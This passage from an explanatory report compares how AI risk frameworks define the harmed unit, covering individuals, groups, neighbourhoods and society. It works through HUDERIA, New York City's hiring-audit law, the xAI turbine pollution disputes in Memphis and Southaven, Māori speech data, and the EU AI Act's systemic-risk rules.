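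The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, applies the same criteria to AI in a method called HUDERIA. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024, and governments are free to use other methods. Assessors first study the context in which a system will operate and decide whether it needs a full assessment. They consult people whom it may affect, rate the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm, and draw up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms. They look at democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights, so they can include a societal harm that injures nobody in particular. (The EU AI Act has a comparable exercise, the fundamental rights impact assessment.)

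For the sample benefits tool, an assessor would record a scope of 2,000 people a year. Scale and reversibility both depend on what a refusal does to a household, since back payments can make up for a month's money arriving late but may not restore a lost home. The sixfold gap doesn't fit any of these criteria directly, so it would appear only if the assessor treated discrimination as a separate harm, perhaps with a scope of 800.

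The UN principles and HUDERIA, like the Berkeley profile for general-purpose models, leave the final weighing to the assessor. If one harm is worse in scale and another in scope, the assessor has to choose which ranks higher and give reasons. This is less convenient than a Canadian impact level, but readers of the assessment can see which judgement decided the ranking.

### A law that counts only groups

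New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers rely on heavily to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. Before using such software, an employer must have an independent audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares groups. For each one, the auditor first calculates the selection rate, the share of its candidates whom the employer hires or moves to the next stage, and then the impact ratio:

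impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

For example, if 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women reach the interview stage, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. If the software scores candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

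The city's rules require these ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories that employers already use in federal reports, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations can show, for example, that a tool selects women and Black candidates at acceptable rates overall but rejects most Black women. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the published summary must still include that category's selection rate.

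New York City's audit does not use the individual as a unit, so it does not check whether the software was right about a particular candidate. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio for groups. An employer whose software gives women an impact ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure and may keep using the software, unless another discrimination law prevents it. The fines, up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, are for a missing audit or notice, not for a low ratio.

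### The four-fifths rule

People who read these audits often compare the ratios with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related.

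The four-fifths rule has always been a rule of thumb. A smaller gap in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few candidates.

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such cases. Congress wrote liability for adverse impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, into employment law in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected candidates can still sue and offer the ratio as evidence, though probably without the government's help.

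### Why 0.98 and six are both correct

Local Law 144 and the 1978 guidelines cover employment, but their arithmetic also applies to the sample benefits tool. The tool approves 39,200 of the 40,000 minority applicants and 358,800 of the 360,000 other applicants.

| Outcome | Minority applicants | Other applicants | Minority rate ÷ other rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 98% | 99.67% | 0.98 |
| Wrongful refusal | 2% | 0.33% | 6 |

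The tool easily passes the four-fifths test, which compares approval rates, despite the sixfold gap in refusal rates. Both ratios describe the same 2,000 refusals. The two groups' rates differ by 1.67 percentage points, which is small relative to an approval rate near 100 per cent but five times the other applicants' refusal rate.

When nearly everyone in both groups is approved, the ratio between their approval rates must be close to 1. The tool would fail the four-fifths test only if the minority's approval rate fell below 79.7 per cent. At that point it would be wrongly refusing more than 8,100 minority applicants a year, at about 61 times the rate for everyone else.

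The test is much more sensitive in hiring, where success is often rare. Suppose an employer hires 2 per cent of the candidates from one group and 0.33 per cent from another. The impact ratio is 0.17, which clearly fails the test, although the rejection rates of 98 and 99.67 per cent are almost equal. These are the numbers from the benefits example with success and failure exchanged. An assessor should therefore choose the outcome that matches the harm. In the benefits case the harm is a wrongful refusal, so the relevant ratio is six. An auditor of hiring software usually can't calculate the rate of wrongful rejections, because nobody has a list of the candidates who should have been hired.

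The benefits tool might still fail the 1978 guidelines under their provision for smaller gaps. The gap is about 45 standard errors, far more than the two or three at which American courts have tended to become suspicious, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Lawyers could argue about whether a gap of 1.67 percentage points matters in practice. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to test for statistical significance.

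### How many employers published an audit

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined how employers responded in the first months of enforcement. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the information a job applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13.

That is under 5 per cent in each case, but it doesn't measure how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with an embarrassing impact ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't. An employer without a published audit may have no such software or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

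The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. City officials had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The difference suggests that the department was missing many cases, although the potential cases are open to dispute and a sample of 32 can't establish a rate for the whole city.

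### Patterns that no applicant could prove

A system that protects individuals by letting each of them appeal also has a weakness. An appeal can correct a wrongful refusal, but it is unlikely to uncover a pattern. If minority applicants ran the same 1 in 300 risk as everyone else, the benefits tool would wrongly refuse about 133 of them a year instead of 800. The excess of 667 can be found only by counting refusals by group. Each of the 800 can prove that she was entitled to the money, but she cannot prove that she is one of the 667, because nothing in her file would distinguish her from a majority applicant who was also wrongly refused.

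The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and satisfactory test scores for its better jobs. The requirements were the same for everyone, so a Black worker who failed to meet them could show only that he lacked a diploma or had a low score. The court considered the effect on Black workers as a group and ruled that the company could not keep the requirements, because it had not shown that they were related to job performance.

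Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found a pattern of this kind in software it uses to recommend whom to investigate for possible benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 in which officials found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic they analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. No claimant could have discovered these disparities from a single investigation. The department nevertheless concluded that they raised no immediate concern about discrimination, citing safeguards such as having a human always make the decision.

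A ratio between groups can also improve while people are treated worse. The benefits agency could bring both ratios to 1 by wrongly refusing 1 in 50 applicants in each group. Wrongful refusals would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, and minority applicants would be no better off.

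## Data-centre turbines in Memphis: harm to a neighbourhood

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that now belongs to SpaceX, runs two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, largely on gas turbines. Dozens of these ran for months without air permits. The harmed unit in this case is the neighbourhood that breathes the exhaust. At least six teams have measured or modelled the pollution. Their results run from a rise of 1 per cent to a rise of 79 per cent, partly because they looked at different pollutants and partly because they averaged over different areas.

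### Permits and lawsuits

The first data centre, Colossus, opened in 2024 near Boxtown, a mostly Black, low-income neighbourhood in southwest Memphis. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *How come I can't breathe?* that by May 2025 xAI had 35 turbines there, none with the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. The surrounding area already led the state in emergency visits for asthma. xAI's consultant argued that temporary pollution sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit, and county officials agreed that the turbines didn't need one. In July 2025, amid local protests, the county approved a permit for 15 turbines with controls.

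For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, state regulators told the company that the turbines were exempt from permits because they were mobile (each sat on a trailer) and temporary (each would stay less than 12 months). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated in January 2026 that such turbines do need permits, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. By then xAI had 27 turbines in Southaven, and by July 2026 it had 69, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Only 14 of the 69 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. In March 2026, Mississippi also approved 41 permanent turbines, all with SCR.

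Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes a family living near the Southaven plant. The children say the noise keeps them awake, and their mother doubts the family could afford to move. The NAACP (2026) told the state that there were homes within half a mile of the plant and an elementary school a mile away. It also objected that the draft permit's emission estimates left out the 27 turbines already on the site. Rozier (2026) reported that a couple of hundred people attended a hearing and none spoke in favour of the permit. Local groups appealed the permit in April through the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm. The Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) quotes the head of one group, who complains that Memphis shares the same air but "was never given a seat at the table".

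The NAACP also sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April, asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that it had relied on the Mississippi regulator's view and that such suits by private groups are unconstitutional. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

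The Justice Department sided with xAI and appealed to harm to a much larger unit, the nation, arguing that shutting down the power source for Colossus 2 would threaten national security. Brown let the department intervene but ruled on 19 October that it could not end the case alone. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department filed its own claim against the NAACP within days, asking for a declaration that it can end the case alone. xAI has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines, though most of those without SCR may stay until some point between March and July 2027.

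### Six sets of numbers

A contractor for the city of Memphis sampled the air at three places on two days in June 2025, for 10 to 13 hours each time. It found no nitrogen dioxide above its detection limit, and the city called the results "definitive and reassuring". Krystal Pollitt, an epidemiologist at Yale, told MLK50 (2025), a Memphis newsroom, that the wind would not have carried xAI's emissions to the sampler at a local church. The equipment also could not detect nitrogen dioxide below about 20 parts per billion, or respirable particles below about 31 micrograms per cubic metre, which is more than three times the annual limit for fine particles that the EPA set in 2024. The neighbours' exposure could therefore have risen considerably without being detected.

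At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide levels before and after June 2024. The average rose by 3 per cent. Peak levels rose by 79 per cent right beside the data centre and by 9 per cent in Boxtown. A University of Memphis team modelled fine particles using satellite data, ground measurements and the company's emission reports. It estimated a rise of only about 1 per cent in an area where levels had long been at or near the federal limit, according to a summary in The Mainstream (2025). A small rise from a high baseline may still affect people's health, but this estimate is the best evidence that the first site changed the local air little.

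The evidence from Southaven is stronger. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly daytime satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide to compare April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years. Within 5 kilometres of the turbines, nitrogen dioxide rose relative to the surrounding area by about half its earlier level, the most anomalous increase at any of 656 urban locations since 2020. The effect halved within about 4 kilometres. About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, of whom 76 per cent are Black and two-thirds live in Tennessee. The two nearest official monitors active in recent years are 25 and 28 kilometres away, and the satellite detected no increase above either.

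How much the turbines emit is less certain. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated from satellite observations of the plume that emissions averaged 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, about 19 times what they expected from the permit for the 41 permanent turbines. Qiang and colleagues used the list of machines, with typical emissions and operating hours, to estimate 216 kilograms an hour for April to July. Gauld and colleagues had multiplied their satellite estimate by 1.78 because their method gave results that were too low at seven power plants with stack monitors. Without that correction, their estimate is 489 kilograms an hour, still more than twice that of Qiang and colleagues. Stack tests of similar turbines and records of gas deliveries support the lower estimate. The temporary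 turbines have no continuous emission monitors, so neither estimate can be checked directly.

Qiang and colleagues use the lower emissions figure to estimate 4.4 early deaths a year from the fine particles that nitrogen oxides form in the air. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure implies about 18. Both estimates leave out ozone, particles that come directly from the turbines, and the effects of nitrogen dioxide itself.

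The sixth estimate covers the 41 permanent turbines and comes from a study that xAI's opponents commissioned. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026), fine particles could rise by 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some communities. The release compares the added risk of death to that from drink-driving crashes, which kill roughly 12,000 Americans a year, or about 1 in 28,000. On that comparison, the worst-affected neighbours would run a slightly higher risk than neighbours of the sample turbines.

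### The area behind the average

Suppose that, of the sample turbines' 20,000 neighbours, the 1,000 in the nearest streets bear a fifth of the harm.

| Area | People | Expected deaths a year | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest streets | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Neighbourhood | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 40,000 |
| County | 900,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| United States | 340 million | 0.5 | 1 in 680 million |

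Under the British limits on individual risk, the risk in the nearest streets is at the edge of what is tolerable, while the risk across the county as a whole looks broadly acceptable. An assessor who counts deaths gets the same total whichever boundary she draws, as long as it includes everyone affected. The boundary matters when she compares an average with a limit, which is how air-quality rules usually work.

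The pollution also drifts out of the neighbourhood. Nitrogen dioxide is concentrated near the turbines, but the particles take hours to form and so spread farther. Qiang and colleagues estimate that only half of the deaths occur within about 150 kilometres. Mississippi accounts for 18 per cent of all the deaths, Tennessee for 35 per cent and the rest of the country for 47 per cent. A tight boundary around the turbines therefore includes the people most exposed to nitrogen dioxide but misses most of the deaths.

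Whether pollution controls look worth buying can depend on which states the assessor counts. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, selective catalytic reduction (SCR) prevents health damage worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost if she counts every state, but less than 0.3 times its cost if she counts only Mississippi. The period matters even more. Over a single year, roughly how long Mississippi lets a temporary turbine stay, the ratio is about 0.18 even with every state included. If a turbine moves from site to site, the controls could fail this test at each one and never be installed.

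The case for the turbines looks strongest when harm is counted across the whole country. Counting nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and direct particles together, Qiang and colleagues find that the fleet does about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal. If xAI had bought the same power from the grid, the country would have gained little on that measure, but the neighbours would have gained a lot because much of the pollution would have been emitted elsewhere.

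### The Unpaid Toll

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Health-Informed Computing*, made this kind of calculation for all US data centres. It started with emissions from the power plants that supply the centres, from backup diesel generators and from chip manufacturing. It then used COBRA, an EPA screening model, to estimate how far the pollution travels and how much it adds to the fine particles in each county. Finally, it used epidemiological studies to estimate the resulting deaths, asthma attacks and lost working days, and assigned a dollar value to each.

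The first version's upper estimate of the total was more than $20 billion a year by 2030. That reflects about 1,300 deaths a year (range 940 to 1,590), according to Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*. Spread over some 130 million American households, $20 billion is about $150 each. But Han and colleagues calculated that the burden per household could be 200 times as high in the worst-affected communities as in less affected ones, partly because poorer households more often live near power plants and generators. This ratio is perhaps more alarming than it should be, since comparison with a very clean county can make it almost arbitrarily large. The dollar burden in the worst-hit counties is a better measure of how badly their residents are affected.

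In *Overestimating data center public health costs*, Mytton thought a newspaper headline about the study was alarmist. The study's total for 2030 depends on forecasts of electricity demand, which could be badly wrong, and on how often operators run their diesel generators. Companies that buy renewable power can also object to a method that attributes the local grid's pollution to them. That objection has some force for a national total but less for a neighbourhood, because a contract with a wind farm in Texas doesn't clean the air beside a coal plant in Ohio.

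Other critics dispute the health models. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the Wisconsin utility We Energies said that a study of its planned gas plants had "used incorrectly" both COBRA and InMAP. InMAP is the main model in Qiang and colleagues' work. Both models are simplified, and their results do depend on the assumptions. When Qiang and colleagues used a newer study of how particles affect mortality, their estimate rose from 4.4 deaths to 8.5. An uncertainty of that size hardly affects a comparison between counties, but it could change whether a filter is worth its price.

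### Can a community lose something its members don't?

US agencies will spend roughly $13 million to prevent one expected death, which makes a 1 in 40,000 risk worth about $325. Suppose the operator of the sample turbines paid each neighbour that sum every year, and all 20,000 gladly accepted. An assessor who added up personal losses before anyone knew who would die would find that all of them had been compensated. The neighbourhood might still decline, as families who could afford to leave did so and the school and churches emptied. But someone who counts only harm to individuals can reply that these are losses to the people who stay, and that $325 was too little.

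A dispute over the Māori language shows the difference between the two views more clearly. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days, to train speech-recognition software. It has refused to sell the recordings. Its licence, based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), lets others use them only in ways that benefit Māori. Meanwhile, Lionbridge, an American supplier of language data, had offered speakers about $45 an hour. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku's staff asked where the Māori audio had come from and who had agreed to its use, and called the model a case of colonisation.

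If every speaker had agreed and taken the $45, each would be better off, but a foreign company could still end up deciding which dialects the software understands and what Māori schools pay for it. No single speaker had the power to make those decisions, so none could give it up. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1990 that some goods are social in this way: a language exists between people, and nobody owns a share of it that they could sell.

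The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply this idea to data. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use, and anyone who works with the data must show how it supports the people's self-determination and put their rights and wellbeing first. The principles respond to an earlier set, FAIR, which is meant to make scientific data easy to find and reuse but does not address who holds power over it. CARE has no severity scale, but it changes whose consent an AI developer needs, so 2,500 signed forms might not be enough.

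Michael Hartney, a legal philosopher, argued in 1991 that communities matter only because of what they contribute to the lives of individuals. On this view, the loss Te Hiku fears would fall on particular people, including Māori who never recorded a word and children who will learn the language from a machine. An assessor who missed that loss counted too few people, and adding the community as a separate victim wouldn't correct her mistake. Chandran Kukathas added a practical worry in 1992: groups contain factions, and their leaders' interests may differ from those of ordinary members. For example, a Māori speaker who needs the $45 might object to the guardians' decision to turn it down.

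Hartney's view seems right about why a language matters, and it can support most of what Te Hiku asks for. The two views lead to different conclusions only if every present and future member would be content to let the language go. In actual disputes, members nearly always disagree with one another, so the pressing problem is who may speak for them, and the CARE principles don't solve it. Te Hiku has a partial answer because it belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, of the far north, though not to all Māori. The neighbourhoods around the Southaven turbines have no such body. Mississippi regulators approved the plant, but two-thirds of the people in the hotspot live in Tennessee.

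## The EU AI Act: persons, groups and society in one law

Canada's questionnaire mainly covers harm to individuals, and New York City's audit covers only harm to groups. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers harm to individuals, groups and society as a whole. It does this through separate rules with different consequences, so the same harm can fall under one rule and outside another.

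### Whom each rule protects

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition does not specify a harmed unit, and other provisions of the Act determine whose harm matters.

Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "that person, another person or group of persons significant harm". A system that tricks pensioners into ruinous loans meets this condition because the pensioners lose money. Damage to a society does not meet it unless a person or group also suffers significant harm.

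In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two similar bans to Article 5 of the Act that protect different units. Companies may not sell AI systems that are meant to make realistic sexual images of an "identifiable natural person" without that person's consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. This ban does not cover pictures of invented adults. The parallel ban on child sexual abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images, which show no real child, partly because such images may normalise violence against children in general.

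Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk and therefore need documentation, testing and human oversight. High-risk systems include safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems used in listed areas like hiring, policing and public benefits. A system in a listed area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to "the health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. The exemption covers minor tasks, such as preparing a file for an official, and never applies to a system that profiles people.

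The fundamental rights impact assessment covers groups as well as individuals. Under *Article 27*, an organisation must identify the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" before using a high-risk system. It must also describe the specific risks to them and plan its response if harm occurs, including how people can complain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services such as housing, and some banks and insurers. They send the result to a national regulator but do not need its approval.

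One victim is enough to make an event a "serious incident", which companies have to report. The definition includes "the death of a person" and serious harm to a person's health. It also includes breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Society as a whole appears in the definition of systemic risk, which applies only to general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

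- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage public health or security, people's safety or rights, or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

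The EU market is an odd choice of harmed unit for an epidemic or a stolen election. The drafters probably included it because the Act rests largely on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Smuha notes that early EU environmental law rested on the same power until the treaties gave environmental policy its own legal basis.

| Rule | Whose harm counts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | A person or a group | 2 February 2025 |
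| Duties for models with systemic risk | Society as a whole, among others; for incident reports, one person | 2 August 2025 |
| Bans on sexual images without consent and on child abuse material | An identifiable person; children in general | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | Natural persons | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Categories of persons, and groups | 2 December 2027 |
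| High-risk rules for products | Natural persons | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 113, which sets the timetable, keeps the original date for the rules on general-purpose models. The rules on harm to society are therefore already in force, while organisations have another year before they must name the groups that a system may harm.

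### Why personal complaints miss societal harm

Smuha published her argument about societal harm in 2021, a few months after the Commission proposed the Act. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes types of harm by whose interest is set back. When a biased face-recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, it sets back that person's interest in fair treatment. What she calls collective harm is harm to a group that consists entirely of such harms to its members. Societal harm is damage to the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which even people the system never scans share.

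Smuha's practical argument doesn't depend on this definition. EU law relies heavily on people to challenge violations of their own rights, and she gives three reasons why they often don't. They may not know that an AI system harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. The harm may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, which she calls the threshold problem. Or they may have agreed to the practice in exchange for a service, without considering how it affects others.

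The threshold problem exists even if societal harm is only the sum of personal losses. If a practice costs 10 million people €2 each, the total loss is €20 million, but nobody will go to court over €2.

The harm is also hard to trace because it often appears only after years of use and may come from many organisations doing the same thing, none of which does much damage alone. A court that examines one organisation's system may find little wrong with it.

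Pollution raises similar difficulties because it can harm people in other countries and future generations. Smuha therefore looks at how environmental law protects an interest that everyone shares, and recommends three of that law's mechanisms for AI.

Public authorities, rather than injured individuals, would enforce standards. Organisations would have to publish an assessment of a system's effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights, and the public could comment before an authority adopted the system. A public body would also collect and publish independent information about AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Everyone would have the right to obtain information, take part in public decisions and challenge them in court, without proving a personal injury. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, already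 gives people such rights in environmental matters.

Smuha concedes that an oil spill is easier to measure than damage to the rule of law. She suggests dividing abstract interests into measurable parts, as existing rule-of-law indices do. Measurement wouldn't end the arguments, though, judging by the six estimates of air pollution in Memphis and Southaven.

### What changed between the proposal and the final Act

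Smuha found that the 2021 proposal provided for public enforcement but little else on her list. Citizens and campaign groups could not file a complaint with the supervisory authority. Under Article 85 of the final Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, whether or not the breach harmed them. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. This substantially answers her criticism, although complainants cannot force an authority to open a case. But only a person affected by a decision has a right under the Act to an explanation of it.

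The fundamental rights impact assessment was also added after the proposal. Public authorities must put a summary of their assessments in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. But unlike with an environmental impact assessment, the public has no right to comment before an authority starts using the system. The Act's recitals only suggest that organisations could involve representatives of the groups concerned. Lawmakers also did not create an equivalent of the European Environment Agency for AI's effects on equality or the rule of law.

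Smuha also objected that the proposed ban on manipulation required physical or psychological harm to an individual. The final ban covers any significant harm to individuals or groups, but still not harm to society. She complained that the proposal did not classify emotion recognition as high-risk. The final law does, and it bars employers and schools from using it except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers also added systems for influencing elections to the high-risk list. However, the Commission can add other uses only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, the same restriction that Smuha criticised in 2021.

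The duties on systemic risk come closest to what she wanted because they refer to society as a whole, but they apply only to the most capable general-purpose models. Her three examples were face recognition, voter profiling and software that helps officials make decisions, and none requires such a model.

### How the Code of Practice selects risks

The Act requires providers of these models to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify a method. Independent experts drafted one for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 as part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant chapter. Providers may comply with the Act in another way.

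A provider that follows the Code has to assess two sets of risks. It selects one set itself, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health or the environment, and concentration of power. The provider lists the risks its model could pose, taking into account past incidents and any information from the AI Office. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

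The drafters chose the other set, and every provider must assess all four risks in it. One is that a model helps somebody carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Another is that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. The remaining two are large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

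In both cases the selection depends on the same characteristics. Three are essential and repeat the Act's definition: the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Six others count in favour of calling a risk systemic:

- It grows as models become more capable.
- It grows with the number of people a model reaches.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
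- It can set off other risks.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code gives these six no weights and does not say how many a risk must have.

The Code's essential characteristics of systemic risk rule out almost all harm to a single person or one neighbourhood, because such harm will hardly ever have a significant impact on the EU market. This applies even to harm to a neighbourhood's environment, although the environment is among the Code's examples. Harm to groups stays in the assessment longer, because a provider has to consider discrimination when it compiles its own list of risks. However, discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks. The Code mentions it there only under manipulation, which may exploit people's protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability.

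Discrimination was probably left out because a risk must be specific to advanced capabilities. Much simpler models than today's can discriminate, and a more capable model might discriminate less. A biased model can reach millions of people, but the harm often builds up slowly, through thousands of separate decisions, and some victims can recover money or have a job application reconsidered. By contrast, a biological attack could spread quickly and would be irreversible for those it killed. It might need only one user with access to a capable model, so reach, the strongest reason to include discrimination, matters least for such an attack.

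The provider must also apply stricter tests to the four compulsory risks. For each one, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For a risk to fundamental rights, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In both cases, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable (CSET, 2025). It must document its reasoning for the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary or nothing at all.

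### The dispute over the short list

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, criticised the first draft of the Code in December 2024. That draft listed six risks, including discrimination at scale. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argues that the list favoured "remote and unlikely hazards" and nearly missed the main danger, unintentional harm from careless commercial use on a huge scale. Its examples include a model marketed as able to summarise a person's history well enough to assign unemployment benefits, and an outage caused by faulty AI-written code in critical systems.

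Hugging Face also objected to where the list came from. Several large developers had already written safety policies about the same dangers, so the draft required little new of them, and people outside those companies had to fight harder to get other harms recognised. Hugging Face has its own interest here, since it speaks for smaller developers who find it harder to pay for elaborate tests. It also called loss of control speculative and attacks with biological or similar weapons a remote concern, when both looked more distant than they do now, but its point about careless use doesn't depend on either judgement.

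In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved further from the critics' position by making it optional for providers to consider large-scale discrimination and several other social harms. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed the law. In the final version, providers must consider all five types of risk, but they still decide which risks, beyond the four compulsory ones, are systemic.

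In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting group say the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They made this point about capabilities to limit the number of companies under the rules, but it also supports a short list of risks. The chapter adds that the drafters took international approaches into account, and refers to the Act's recital 110.

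That recital supports the critics more than the drafters. It lists risks identified in international approaches, including bias and discrimination that could harm "individuals, communities or societies". The drafters can reply that a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot override the definition in Article 3. They have the better case on the wording of that definition, because discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models.

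A short list is also easier to defend because other parts of the Act deal with discrimination. Hugging Face's example, a model that assigns unemployment benefits, would be part of a high-risk system, and anyone using it for a public authority would have to assess its effect on groups. But those rules do not apply until December 2027. For now, a model's provider may be the only company with a duty under the Act to consider such a harm, and it may decide that the harm is not systemic.

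The division of labour has a second weakness, which will remain after 2027. Suppose that 20 public agencies across the EU adopt tools like the sample benefits tool, all built on one model with the same bias. Each agency would assess its own 800 wrongful refusals in the minority, but none would have to assess the total of 16,000 or ask whether a family wrongly refused by one agency would face the same bias at another. The model's provider is best placed to notice the pattern, so there is a good case for making discrimination at scale a fifth compulsory risk, though the definition would first have to change.

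### The benefits tool under the Act

The sample benefits tool would be high-risk. Public benefits are on the Act's list, and the exception for minor tasks does not apply because the tool profiles applicants by evaluating their personal circumstances. This classification does not depend on the error rate, which is 1 in 200 overall and 1 in 50 for the minority.

The agency would then have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. If it treated all 400,000 applicants as one category, the sixfold gap could remain hidden. To find the gap, it would need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law usually makes difficult to record. The Omnibus makes this easier by allowing providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The tool's provider must in any case check its data for biases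 that could lead to discrimination, but the agency can choose whether to use the new permission to look for bias.

An assessment that reported the gap would not automatically stop the agency from using the tool, because the Act, like New York City's law, sets no maximum gap. But EU law also prohibits ethnic discrimination in social security, including adverse impact that the agency cannot justify. If the gap broke that law, it would be a serious incident, which the provider would have to report. A wrongful refusal that looks like an ordinary mistake in one applicant's file could therefore become part of a reportable breach once somebody compares the groups.

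Under the Act's timetable, the agency can delay compliance until 2 August 2030 if it starts using the tool before 2 December 2027 and makes no significant changes to the design. At the sample rates, the tool would wrongly refuse about 5,300 people in the two years and eight months between those dates, including more than 2,100 in the minority.

### The chatbot deaths under the Act

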